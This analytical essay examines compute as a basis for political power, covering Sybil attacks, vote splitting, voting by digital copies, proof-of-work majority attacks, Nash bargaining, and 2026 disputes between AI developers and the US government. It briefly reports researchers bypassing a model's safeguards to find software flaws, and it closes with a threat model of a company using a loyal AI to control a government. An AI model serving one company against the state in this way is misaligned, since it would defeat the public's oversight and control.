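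*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined whether a computer network could prevent one participant from posing as many without a central authority that checks identities. One possible defence is to make each identity prove that it has its own resources. The network sends every identity a different puzzle, which takes a lot of calculation to solve but very little to check. An attacker with 50 identities must solve 50 puzzles in the time an honest participant takes to solve one.

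Douceur proved that under this defence, an attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest participant the network wants to admit can present *ρ* identities. A company with as much computing power as 100,000 laptops can pass as 100,000 laptop owners. Harder puzzles do not help, because they exclude the laptop owners before the company. The defence therefore allocates votes by computing power rather than by person, which is close to how proof-of-work operates.

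The network must also test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, an attacker can create any number of identities by using the same computer to solve each one's puzzle in turn. Letting established members vouch for new ones also fails once the attacker has enough false members to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, a large network could prevent such attacks only under unrealistic conditions, including nearly equal resources for everyone.

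Elections normally have such an authority. In the votes on data centres, election offices kept registers of residents, so a company could not add voters by running more software. Public consultations usually have weaker checks. When the United States Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that a single college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Today's AI agents can write a different comment for each invented person, which removes one of the easiest signs of fraud. Officials do not have to follow the majority in a consultation. False comments have the most influence when officials use the count as a measure of public opinion, and may have little if officials look only for new arguments.

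### Rules that reward splitting

A voting rule can be designed to reduce the advantage of large holders by giving them less than proportional weight. In 1946, as Gafni and colleagues recount, the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose suggested giving countries seats at the United Nations in proportion to the square root of their populations. A similar rule for compute could give each holder a number of votes equal to the square root of its credits. A holder with 100 credits would get 10 votes, and one with 10,000 credits would get 100 votes.

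But a holder can defeat this rule by splitting its credits among several identities. If 100 credits are divided equally among four identities, each gets 5 votes, for a total of 20. If *W* credits must pay for both the identities and the votes, and each identity costs *c*, then *k* identities produce √(*k*(*W* − *kc*)) votes. Spending half the credits on identities maximizes this total, at *W*/(2√*c*) votes. At one credit per identity, a holder with 100 credits gets 50 votes and a holder with 10,000 gets 5,000. If both split this way, votes are again proportional to credits. If only the larger holder splits, its advantage is about 500 to 1, five times what it would be under a proportional rule.

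Any rule that gives a holder less than double the votes for double the computing power creates some incentive to split into several identities, unless new identities are expensive enough. A rule that gives more than double creates an incentive to merge. If votes are proportional to computing power, neither splitting nor merging changes the total number of votes, but splitting can still change a power index. Suppose one holder has 9 units, another has 1, and a motion needs all 10 to pass. Each holder has half of the power. If the larger holder splits into nine voters with one unit each, all ten voters have equal power, and its nine identities together have 90 percent.

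The larger holder cannot pass or block anything it could not before. Gafni and colleagues point out that splitting in such a game may not change a voter's influence but may still help it extract payments for its support, for example if every party whose consent was necessary received an equal fee. A split can also leave a voter worse off. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) derives limits on how much a voter can gain or lose by splitting. Even deciding whether an equal split in two would help is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

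### Votes for copies

So far, the extra voters have been fake. A register would not solve the problem if someone who controls computing capacity could create voters with a genuine claim to vote. *Ideas wanted*, an early online discussion of the problem, asked what would happen to "one person, one vote" if people could run as software and copy themselves.

Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that democracy as we know it could not easily survive if computing power counted as votes. They start from the view that some AI systems could be conscious and have interests that matter as much as ours. If two minds work the same way and have the same experiences, it seems unfair to give one fewer rights because it runs on a chip or began as a copy. But software can multiply as fast as its owner can supply hardware, so equal votes would soon give digital minds a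 huge majority and control over taxes, welfare payments and property law. If the owner can also choose what those minds want, whoever can afford the most "voting-clones" wins elections.

The argument fails if such minds are impossible or have no moral claim to a vote, and nobody has settled either question. It also depends on copies being politically predictable, because making a million copies of a mind would not reliably win an election if they soon disagreed with one another. Shulman and Bostrom think that humans who could duplicate themselves would face the same problem and would change their constitutions to deal with it. They suggest that similar changes for digital minds need not be unfair.

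One proposal is that anyone who makes copies of themselves should share a single vote with them. A thousand copies would then have about a thousandth of a vote each, so copying would add no votes. But copies may live apart for decades and become as different as siblings, and it would be hard to justify giving each of them a thousandth of a citizen's vote for life. The rule also fixes the total voting power of each original voter and its descendants, so political rights would depend on ancestry. It does not cover a mind that a company designs from scratch, since there is no original vote to share. If every new design got its own vote, the company could create more votes by producing more designs.

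Another approach is to give less weight to voters who are similar. Suppose the votes of any two members of a bloc of *n* voters have a correlation of *ρ*. Statisticians would treat the bloc as containing about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent voters, a number that never exceeds 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of just 0.01, a million copies would count as about 100 voters. But so would a million citizens who joined the same party because they agreed with it. To avoid reducing the citizens' weight, the rule would have to measure how similar the minds are rather than how they vote, and a designer could then get around it by making copies that differ in everything except their political loyalties. Whoever decides which differences count would also have great influence over the result.

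The remaining option is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits with a quota, or a deposit large enough to support each new mind. Such limits would restrict reproduction, which most people think humans should be free to do, although people might accept limits on themselves if they could produce a baby every few minutes. Bostrom and Shulman conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

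Enforcement would be intrusive, because anyone with enough chips could make copies in private. Bostrom and Shulman accept that governments would need to be able to monitor privately owned computers. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, so that people have less reason to make them. Such a limit would punish the copies for something their maker did, and could leave a large population permanently without an equal vote. A government that issued the permits could also favour its own supporters, so the power to decide elections might pass from the owners of compute to the officials who license them.

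## What proof-of-work networks show

Bitcoin and similar networks already give formal weight to compute, without officials who register voters or license copies. Bitcoin has run since 2009, and its history shows who ends up with the compute when compute decides outcomes, and which decisions the holders still can't make.

### How calculation earns the right to add a block

Bitcoin keeps a public record of payments, the blockchain, which computers around the world store and check. Budish (2024) explains in *Trust at Scale* how new entries are added. Users announce the payments they want to make, each signed with a private key, a number that only the owner of the coins should know. Participants called miners choose some of these payments and arrange them in a block that refers to the previous one. A miner then adds a random string to the block and runs it through a hash function, a formula whose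 output nobody can predict without calculating it. If the output starts with enough zeros, the miner wins. Otherwise, the miner tries another string. The winning output for one block in January 2024 began with 19 zeros, which happens about once in 75 billion trillion tries.

The winner publishes the block, which anyone can check almost instantly, and receives new coins (3.125 bitcoins per block since April 2024) plus fees from users. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty so that a new block appears every ten minutes on average, no matter how much compute miners add.

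As in the game of random draws, a miner's chance of winning equals its share of the tries, so decisiveness (*m*) is 1. In practice *m* is very slightly higher, because two miners sometimes find a block at nearly the same time and only one block survives. *Impact of Temporary Fork on the Evolution of Mining Pools* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes that a large miner faces this risk less, since it does not compete with itself. If news of a block takes six seconds to spread, a miner with 30 percent of the compute faces a competing block about 0.7 percent of the time, and one with 1 percent of the compute about 1 percent of the time. The larger miner's advantage grows when decisions are faster. If blocks came every 15 seconds, the figures would be 23 and 33 percent.

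When two versions of the record conflict, miners are supposed to continue the one that took the most calculation to build. This rule makes mining less like a lottery and more like a majority vote. If holder A's share of the compute rose from 45 to 51 percent, A could ignore the blocks that B and C found and still build the longer chain, so it could eventually add every block.

A holder with a majority of the network's computing power can decide which payments enter the record and in what order. It can shut out particular users, and it can cancel its own recent payments and spend the same coins again. But it can't spend other people's coins, because it doesn't have their keys. It also can't award itself extra coins, because other participants' software would reject the block.

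### Who stays in the contest

Mining resembles the contest between North and South for a fixed prize, with more players. Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021), in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, model miners who choose how much compute to run, measured by hash rate, the number of tries per second. A miner with hash rate *h* and cost *c* per unit earns

*R* × *h*/*H* − *ch* − (*γ*/2)*h*²

where *R* is the total reward and *H* is everyone's hash rate combined. The last term reflects limited capacity, such as a contract that caps a miner's supply of cheap electricity. The larger *γ* is, the faster the cost of expansion rises.

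In equilibrium, a miner is active only if its cost per unit of hash rate, *c*, is below the reward per unit, *R*/*H*. If capacity is unlimited (*γ* = 0) and *n* miners are active, each one's share of the compute is 1 − (*n* − 1)*c*/*S*, where *S* is the sum of their costs per unit. Because this share must be positive, the least efficient of 20 active miners can have costs at most about 5 percent above the average.

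Suppose A, B and C have costs of $55, $65 and $80 per unit. The formula gives them 45, 35 and 20 percent of the compute. Now suppose a manufacturer releases chips that would cut the cost to $50, but because switching is expensive, each buyer closes only half the gap between its old cost and $50. The table shows the result, along with a case in which only A gets better chips.

| | A's share | B's share | C's share |
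|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new chips | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| All three buy them | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Only A and B buy them | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| Only A gets better chips, and its cost falls to $30 | 66% | 26% | 9% |

Better hardware makes mining less concentrated if miners with less efficient machines can buy it, since they gain the most from upgrading, but more concentrated if only the leading miner can get it. Capponi and colleagues expect it to make Bitcoin mining less concentrated because the main manufacturers sell most of their chips to others. Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, reported in 2018 that 95 percent of its revenue came from selling mining hardware.

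Capacity limits also help smaller miners, because the most efficient miners cannot expand fast enough to take all of the extra reward when rewards rise. Without these limits, a doubling of the reward would lead every active miner to double its hash rate, and nobody new could enter. Capponi and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in the Bitcoin reward was historically followed by a rise of only about 3 percent in total hash rate, which suggests that the limits are real. When the reward per block halved in 2020, many small and inefficient mining farms shut down.

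When a rival's costs rise, a miner with less than half of the compute adds capacity, but a miner with more than half reduces its capacity, and its share still grows.

Li, Reppen and Sircar (2019) are less optimistic in *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining*. In a mean-field game, each player responds to the average behaviour of a very large crowd, so the model can follow thousands of miners over time. These miners are risk-averse and must stop if their money runs out. Poorer miners therefore mine less or not at all, because they are less able to withstand a run of bad luck than richer ones. In one simulation, the fraction of miners with more than 100 units of wealth rose from 2 to 18 percent, and their share of profits rose from 4 to 41 percent. When miners could instead borrow freely and their risk aversion did not depend on wealth, rich and poor miners ran the same amount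 of compute.

The two models make opposite predictions about how a rise in the price of bitcoin affects the concentration of mining. Capponi and colleagues find that mining spreads out, because large miners run into capacity limits. Li and colleagues find that it becomes more concentrated, because each block becomes a bigger gamble that poorer miners can't afford to lose. Which prediction holds depends on whether miners run short of electricity or money first. Surveys cited by Capponi and colleagues give some support to both, since large miners commonly run at full capacity and small ones worry about finding the capital to replace their machines.

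### Pools and the people who run them

A miner with a millionth of Bitcoin's compute would wait 19 years, on average, to find a block. Almost all miners therefore join pools, which combine their members' compute and divide the rewards. Pools remove much of the risk that drives the results of Li and colleagues, but they leave the choice of what goes into each block to very few pool operators.

In 2025, Foundry USA, the largest pool, found about 30 percent of Bitcoin's blocks and AntPool somewhat under 20 percent, together close to a majority. ViaBTC and F2Pool each found roughly a tenth. *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a guide from Spark, a company in the bitcoin business, still described five pools as controlling block production in 2026. It also notes that AntPool found seven blocks in a row in July 2025, but a pool with a fifth of the compute should have such a run by luck about once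 every two years.

*Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* offers a reason to think that no pool will take over. Cong, He and colleagues (2021) argue that a large pool has more reason to care about its effect on the total hash rate, because extra compute makes mining harder for everyone, including the pool's existing members. A large pool therefore charges higher fees, attracts disproportionately few new miners and grows more slowly than its rivals. However, Spark reports that after the reward halved again in 2024, miners moved to larger pools that charged no fees and paid members for their work whether or not the pool found a block. If that is accurate, fees did little to slow the growth of large pools when margins were thin, although a vendor's page is not strong evidence on fees.

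A pool's share of the compute also overstates its power in one way, because the members own the machines and can leave. In 2014, a pool called Ghash.io came close to half of Bitcoin's compute. It showed no sign of planning an attack, but miners objected and some left. Capponi and colleagues argue that members would leave a pool that abused a majority of the compute, because their income depends on Bitcoin's reputation.

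In another way, the shares understate concentration. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Are Mining Pools Becoming a Problem*, about twelve pool operators choose the contents of blocks, and some users deal with them directly. Several pools may use the same supplier's list of payments, which would leave fewer independent decision-makers than pools. Many miners may never actively choose a pool, because Bitmain ships its machines with AntPool as the default.

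### What it costs to deter a majority

Budish asks how much a network must pay its miners to make an attack by a majority unprofitable. Miners join until the reward for a block, *p*, just covers the cost of all the compute competing for it. An outsider who wants a majority must bring even more compute than the honest miners have and run it for a while. Suppose this costs *k* times as much as the honest miners spend on one block, and the attacker stands to gain *V*. The attack is unprofitable only if *kp* is greater than *V*, so the network must pay

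*p* > *V*/*k*

for every block, whether or not anyone ever attacks.

In Budish's main example, *k* is about 20, so the network must spend 5 percent of the attacker's potential gain every ten minutes. Deterring a $1 billion attack would take $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year. Bitcoin's miners have received about $250,000 per block in recent years, which by this formula would deter only attackers with less than $5 million to gain. That threshold could be even lower, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks it adds.

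The cost of proof-of-work protection rises in direct proportion to the amount at stake. Ordinary law enforcement is much cheaper, because one police force can protect many banks and the threat of prison deters people from committing crimes. A bank that relied on Bitcoin's method would need enough guards on duty at all times to outnumber any gang that might rob it.

Yet nobody has carried out such an attack on Bitcoin, even though far more than $5 million is at stake. Budish attributes this to the specialised chips that miners have relied on since 2013. These chips compute Bitcoin's hash function and are useless for almost anything else. General-purpose machines cannot compete. Budish estimates that all of Amazon Web Services' computers together would add only about 0.05 percent to Bitcoin's hash rate.

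An attacker would therefore have to own the right chips, which would lose their value if the attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin. Budish puts the value of all mining chips at about $12.5 billion. If an outsider had to buy that amount of chips and the attack made them worthless, the outsider would lose money unless it gained at least $12.5 billion from the attack, 2,500 times the earlier threshold.

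This protection works only if an attack ruins the system, which also harms its users. It fails against anyone who would profit from the ruin. In April 2024, traders held about $24 billion of Bitcoin futures on the major cryptocurrency exchanges, so a saboteur who bet on a fall in the price could have gained a lot. Smaller networks are even more vulnerable, because an attacker can often rent enough compute and so owns no chips that would lose value. Capponi and colleagues cite a monitoring project at MIT that detected more than 40 successful attacks on proof-of-work currencies in about two years, some of them apparently with rented compute.

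### Qubic and Monero

A campaign in 2025 tested Monero, a currency for private payments that is mined without specialised chips. Its developers chose a hash function that suits ordinary processors so that people could mine at home, but this also means that miners can arrive from elsewhere and leave with machines that are still useful for other work.

Qubic, a rival project that pays people in its own token for the use of their computers, directed its participants to mine Monero. On 12 August 2025 it claimed to control more than 51 percent of Monero's compute. Researchers who later reconstructed its blocks from network data estimated its share at roughly a quarter to a third during the most intense periods, and found no sustained majority. Qubic still replaced six recent blocks in August and 18 in September, and the September episode cancelled more than a hundred payments. A large minority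 can sometimes do this because finding blocks is partly luck.

Although the measurements did not support the claim, it led Kraken, a large exchange, to suspend Monero deposits and later to require a much longer wait before accepting a payment as final. Monero kept running, and Qubic did not take control of the network's rules.

Shares of compute are hard to verify in a case like this because outsiders see only the blocks that each miner finds. Monero adds about 30 blocks an hour. A miner with a third of the compute will, by chance, find more than half of an hour's blocks about once every 50 hours. It could then truthfully report finding most of that hour's blocks without ever having had most of the compute. A network that gives power to compute needs a way to measure it before false claims can spread.

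### Changing the rules

The power to decide the order of payments is separate from the power to decide which payments are valid. Each participant's software checks every block against its own copy of the rules and discards any block that breaks them, no matter how much computation went into it.

This gives miners more power to tighten the rules than to loosen them. A majority can make the rules stricter, for example by refusing to build on blocks that contain a certain kind of payment, because everyone else's software will still accept the stricter blocks. To loosen the rules, miners need other people to install new software. Miners can signal support for a change by including a marker in their blocks, but the marker only indicates that they are ready for it.

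In 2017, Bitcoin's users, miners and companies were arguing about how many payments a block should hold. One proposal, SegWit, would make more room by changing how blocks store signatures. It was to take effect once miners signalled support in 95 percent of the blocks in a two-week period, but for months they did so in only about 30 percent. Some users announced that from 1 August their software would reject blocks from miners who did not signal. In May, a group of companies and miners with more than 80 percent of Bitcoin's computing power agreed on a compromise, SegWit2x, to adopt SegWit first and double the block size limit later.

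SegWit took effect in August. Supporters of user power credit the threat to reject blocks, but the agreement among miners and companies also made activation more likely, so we can't tell which mattered more.

The second half of the compromise is better evidence. Doubling the limit meant loosening the rules, which required users to change their software. Many users and most of the developers of Bitcoin's main software refused. The organisers called off the change on 8 November, about a week before it was due, because they had not built enough agreement, even though most miners were still signalling support.

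Prices help to explain why support from most of the compute was not enough. A split would have created two coins, and miners' earnings on each chain would have depended on what buyers would pay for its coin. Traders were already betting that the SegWit2x coin would be worth much less. Suppose the original coin sold for four times as much. Each calculation would at first earn four times as much on the original chain, and miners would switch to it until both chains paid equally. At that point, 80 percent of the compute would be on the original chain, whatever miners had signalled beforehand.

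Signalling went differently in 2026. A dispute had begun in 2025 over images and other data that people store in Bitcoin payments. Miners did not vote on a rule change by signalling that year. The developers of Bitcoin Core, the most widely used Bitcoin software, relaxed its default limit on such data, which did not require miners' consent. Opponents responded with BIP-110, which Faridi (2026), in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal*, describes as a temporary limit on non-financial data to reduce what supporters of the proposal considered spam.

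BIP-110 would have made the rules stricter, so a majority of miners could have imposed it, but they chose not to. On 8 August 2026, software that enforced the proposal began to reject blocks that did not signal support. According to Dashjr's *Draft BIP*, a technical proposal from the losing side, nearly all miners kept producing such blocks. Dashjr calls those blocks invalid and accuses the miners of attempting a hostile change to Bitcoin. He is right that the blocks were invalid under the rules in his software, but most of the network was using different rules, under which his side had split off.

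The supporters' chain stalled. A chain that keeps 1 percent of the miners adds a block about every 17 hours and would take nearly four years to reach the next difficulty adjustment. The supporters then adopted a different hash function, which Bitcoin's specialised chips can't compute. They no longer depended on the existing miners, but their chain also lacked the hardware that protects Bitcoin. Faridi warned that without safeguards, reviving the chain could also let a payment made on one chain go through on the other.

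Users could refuse a change in both years, but refusal had far more effect in 2017, probably because of who refused. A user who runs the software but holds and trades little bitcoin has almost no effect on its price, so miners lose little by ignoring that user. Most of the power to refuse belongs to large holders, exchanges and merchants, so it is distributed unequally, as compute is.

### What carries over to AI compute

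The economics of mining applies fairly well to AI. AI companies also face limits on electricity and chips, which can leave room for smaller rivals when demand grows. Better chips can spread AI capability or concentrate it, depending on who can buy them, as was the case for A, B and C. A company that designs its own chips and keeps the best for itself is in A's position in the last row of the table. The relationship between pools and their members has a parallel in cloud computing, where one company may run a model on another company's chips. But a miner can change pools in minutes, while an AI developer may need months to move its work to another cloud.

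Effort accumulates in AI development but not in mining. Past tries do not improve a miner's chance of finding the next block, so a leader that switches off its machines loses its advantage. An AI developer that trains a good model can keep using it and use it to build the next one. Mining also has a fixed reward and one narrow task, whereas a better AI model can create new markets. Applying results about how mining shares stabilize to AI may therefore make leads in AI look less durable than they are.

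Proof-of-work also depends on answers that are hard to find and very easy to check. Most AI work lacks this property, so a body that allocated votes by AI compute would have to audit its members' chips. Unverified reports can matter a great deal, as Qubic's claim shows.

In Budish's terms, AI chips are closer to the hardware that mines Monero than to the hardware that mines Bitcoin, because they can do many jobs for many customers. A company that used them to capture one decision-making body could put them to other work if that body collapsed, so it would not automatically lose its investment, whereas an attacker on Bitcoin might. The deterrent would have to come from outside, for example from courts that could fine the company or regulators that could restrict its access to chips.

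Users' power to refuse a change carries over least well to AI. Bitcoin's users could easily reject SegWit2x because they already had the software, a full copy of the record and coins that would exist on both sides of a split. People who run an open AI model on their own hardware are in a similar position, since they can ignore an update they dislike. A business that depends on a model in someone else's data centre has no copy of it, so its refusal matters only if it has a good enough outside option.

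## Bargaining between compute owners and governments

A company that owns compute can refuse to serve a government or move its machines to another country, while the government can refuse the company a licence, tax it or seize its machines. Both usually gain from an agreement, and the terms depend on what each would get without one.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose an agreement is worth *S* in total, and the two sides can divide *S* however they like by paying each other. If they fail to agree, they get their outside options, *d*₁ and *d*₂. The surplus is the extra value that agreement creates, *S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂. If it is negative, no deal can satisfy both sides.

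In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed four conditions for a reasonable deal. It should waste nothing, and it should treat the sides alike if their positions are alike. It should not depend on the units in which each side measures its payoff. It should also stay the same if someone removes options that the sides would not have chosen anyway. Only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. With a fixed surplus to divide, that product is largest when the gains are equal, so side 1 gets

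*d*₁ + (*S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = (*S* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

Each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus. If one side's outside option improves by a dollar, that side gets 50 cents more and the other gets 50 cents less.

Suppose North, the cloud company from the earlier examples, runs a data centre that serves a state's hospitals, tax office and businesses. The arrangement is worth a combined $10 billion a year to North and the state. If talks fail, North can move its chips abroad and earn $3 billion a year, and the state can buy a worse service from South, which it values at $2 billion a year. In the table, one of these outside options changes at a time, and all amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

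| | North's outside option | State's outside option | North gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Another country makes North a better offer | 5 | 2 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| No other country has power or land for North's chips | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| South's service improves | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| South closes, and public services would fail without North | 3 | −4 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

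Compute is not in the formula, so it affects the outcome only by changing the outside options. North could own most of the world's chips and still get only 4 if they all depended on one state's power stations, land and courts. A much smaller company could get 8.5 if the state's hospitals ran on its model and nobody else could supply a replacement.

### Threats that hurt both sides

The starting point already assumes that the state would refuse North a licence if talks failed. A tax can strengthen the state's position further. If the state could collect $1 billion from North even without a deal, North's outside option would fall to $2 billion and the state's would rise to $3 billion. The state would then get $5.5 billion from a deal, $1 billion more than before.

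If the state seized the chips before North could move them, North's outside option would fall from 3 to 0. But the state would not get North's engineers, and other investors might leave. If this lowered the state's own outside option from 2 to 1, threatening to seize the chips would still raise the state's share of a deal from 4.5 to 5.5. If it lowered the state's outside option to −3, the threat would reduce the state's share to 3.5. In this model, a threat helps the side that makes it only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side making it.

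The same is true of North. If it could switch off its services overnight, which would reduce the state's payoff by 4 and North's by 1, North's share would rise from 5.5 to 7. The other side must also believe the threat, and as in the game of Chicken, that is harder when carrying it out would hurt the side making it.

If both sides expect to settle eventually, the terms can depend more on what each loses per day of the dispute than on what it would get by leaving for good. In models where the sides take turns making offers, a party's option to leave does not affect the terms if it is worse than the deal the party can get by staying, because nobody expects the party to use it. A company that loses its customers within hours is therefore in a weak position even if it could rebuild elsewhere in two years.

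### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government sent a letter on 12 June ordering the company to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

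The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Administration officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had not taken the problem seriously, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve it.

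The government could easily carry out its threat. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official told Congress the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The order's legal basis was weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, but someone who sends a prompt to Fable never sees the model's weights or code. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but Anthropic complied and negotiated. A court victory months later would have helped Anthropic much less than a quick settlement, because competitors soon release newer models.

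The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were back on 1 July, although Mythos 5 was available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with its testers and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Compute was therefore one of Anthropic's concessions in this negotiation rather than a threat.

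The outcome broadly fits the model. Anthropic was losing the use of a product it had released to hundreds of millions of people, and its customers could switch to a rival. The government had other suppliers, and by 26 June OpenAI had a model of similar ability. Anthropic made most of the visible concessions, even though Epoch AI estimates that it used about a fifth of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025.

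We can't infer from this episode whether the two sides split the surplus equally. Some of Anthropic's promises extended work it was already doing, and it had said publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. The government also had reason to settle. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that losing the models had hurt allies' cyber capabilities. Officials may simply have changed their minds after seeing more evidence. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

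Amazon's part in the dispute suggests that an owner of compute can also gain influence by persuading a government to act, without having to break its own contract. The Miami Herald (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest financial backer and main provider of infrastructure. Amazon could have threatened to withhold chips, but its chief executive called the Treasury secretary instead. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) found that at least five other companies also called officials. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, so a security concern is at least as plausible as a commercial motive.

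### When there is no deal

An earlier dispute with the Pentagon ended without an agreement. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that Anthropic's model Claude was supporting American operations in Iran at the time. That dependence might have given the company leverage, but the Pentagon had a substitute in OpenAI, which agreed to supply its classified systems.

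Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its refusal is still consistent with Nash's model if it thought allowing those uses would be even worse. The surplus would then have been negative, and even a better negotiator could not have found a deal.

The courts later improved Anthropic's outside option, but only in part. In August, a judge in California blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Independent courts can limit what a state can threaten, but only one of these rulings favored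 Anthropic, and both came months after the designation.

### A voluntary limit on OpenAI

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI agreed and gave the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default. The government approved a broad release on 8 July, so compliance delayed OpenAI by about two weeks.

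The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. In bargaining, a believable threat works without being carried out. But the evidence that the threat affected OpenAI is limited. A source told Axios that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

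The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, asks agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before other partners. The scheme is voluntary on paper, and the order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to force Anthropic's withdrawal.

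*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, also calls the result a de facto licensing system. That is a fair description of what happened to these two companies, because the government chooses the outside option of a developer that declines a request. Two cases do not establish that every refusal would bring a penalty. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or who may see it. This secrecy probably helps the government, since a developer cannot easily tell whether it is getting worse terms than its rivals.

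The companies' position would be stronger if they acted together, because the government can replace any one company but could not easily replace the whole industry. Segal contrasts the $3.3 billion that the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Suppose that having either of two leading models is worth $10 billion a year to the state, and having both is worth $11 billion. Either supplier alone can threaten a loss of only $1 billion, while the two together can threaten a loss of $11 billion. Companies can also spend on elections to try to change who governs, although their spending in 2026 had little visible success.

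### Could a company overpower nations?

A week before the order to Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, described how this balance could reverse. Cotra's argument, in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), has five main premises.

1. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example to find and repair software flaws before attackers use them.
2. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same few months will become a much larger gap in capability.
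3. The leader's AI could then become so powerful that neither human institutions nor rival AI systems could defend against it.
4. If the government relied on that AI for protection, a company that had trained it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive could control the government from within.
5. If the company kept the AI to itself, it might quickly develop weapons that threatened the American military.

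In Nash's terms, the state would be in the last row of the table, with no substitute and a very poor outside option. Under the fifth premise, the company's outside option would also improve, because the company would no longer need the state's permission or protection.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise, as a simple calculation shows. If the leader is three months ahead and effective compute triples each year, its lead is about 1.3 to 1. If research becomes ten times as fast, three months equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and the lead grows to nearly 16 to 1. With a decisiveness (*m*) of 0.6, the leader's chance of winning a contest would rise from 54 to 84 percent. This large advantage still falls short of the total superiority that the third premise requires. To reach that, the leader would need a higher *m*, a longer lead or an even greater acceleration.

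The objection that rivals are close is therefore a good one today. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 just 17 days after Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, and a source told Axios that the government had intervened because the new model's abilities were similar to Mythos's. Cotra accepts that the companies are close now. The disagreement is about whether a rival three months behind could still defend anyone during those months. A company with such a brief lead would have to turn better software into weapons, or into control of the government's systems, before its rivals caught up. Taking control of systems it already runs would be much faster than building weapons, so the fourth premise seems more threatening than the fifth.

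States also have a monopoly on force. They can arrest executives, send soldiers to a data centre or nationalise the company. Linch, a reader, replied to Cotra that full or partial nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The order of 12 June supports this view, since one letter took a leading company's best models off the market in an evening. In China, Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party controls the technology companies.

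This objection is weakest in the situation that worries Cotra most. Force depends on soldiers, police and communications, and if all of these relied on one company's AI, the state might be unable to use force against that company. The state would have to act before then, and it would need to know how capable the company's internal models were. Nationalisation would also leave the power concentrated, but in the government. The Center for American Progress warns, for example, that an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party.

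Physical dependence is another limit. Even a superhuman AI needs chips, cooling and electricity, and Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the compute they use. Cutting off power stops a data centre at once, but cutting off new chips leaves the existing ones running for years. If a company led by only a few months, a ban on chip sales would probably take effect too late. Cutting the power would also immediately hurt a state that relied on the company's AI to run its hospitals and defences.

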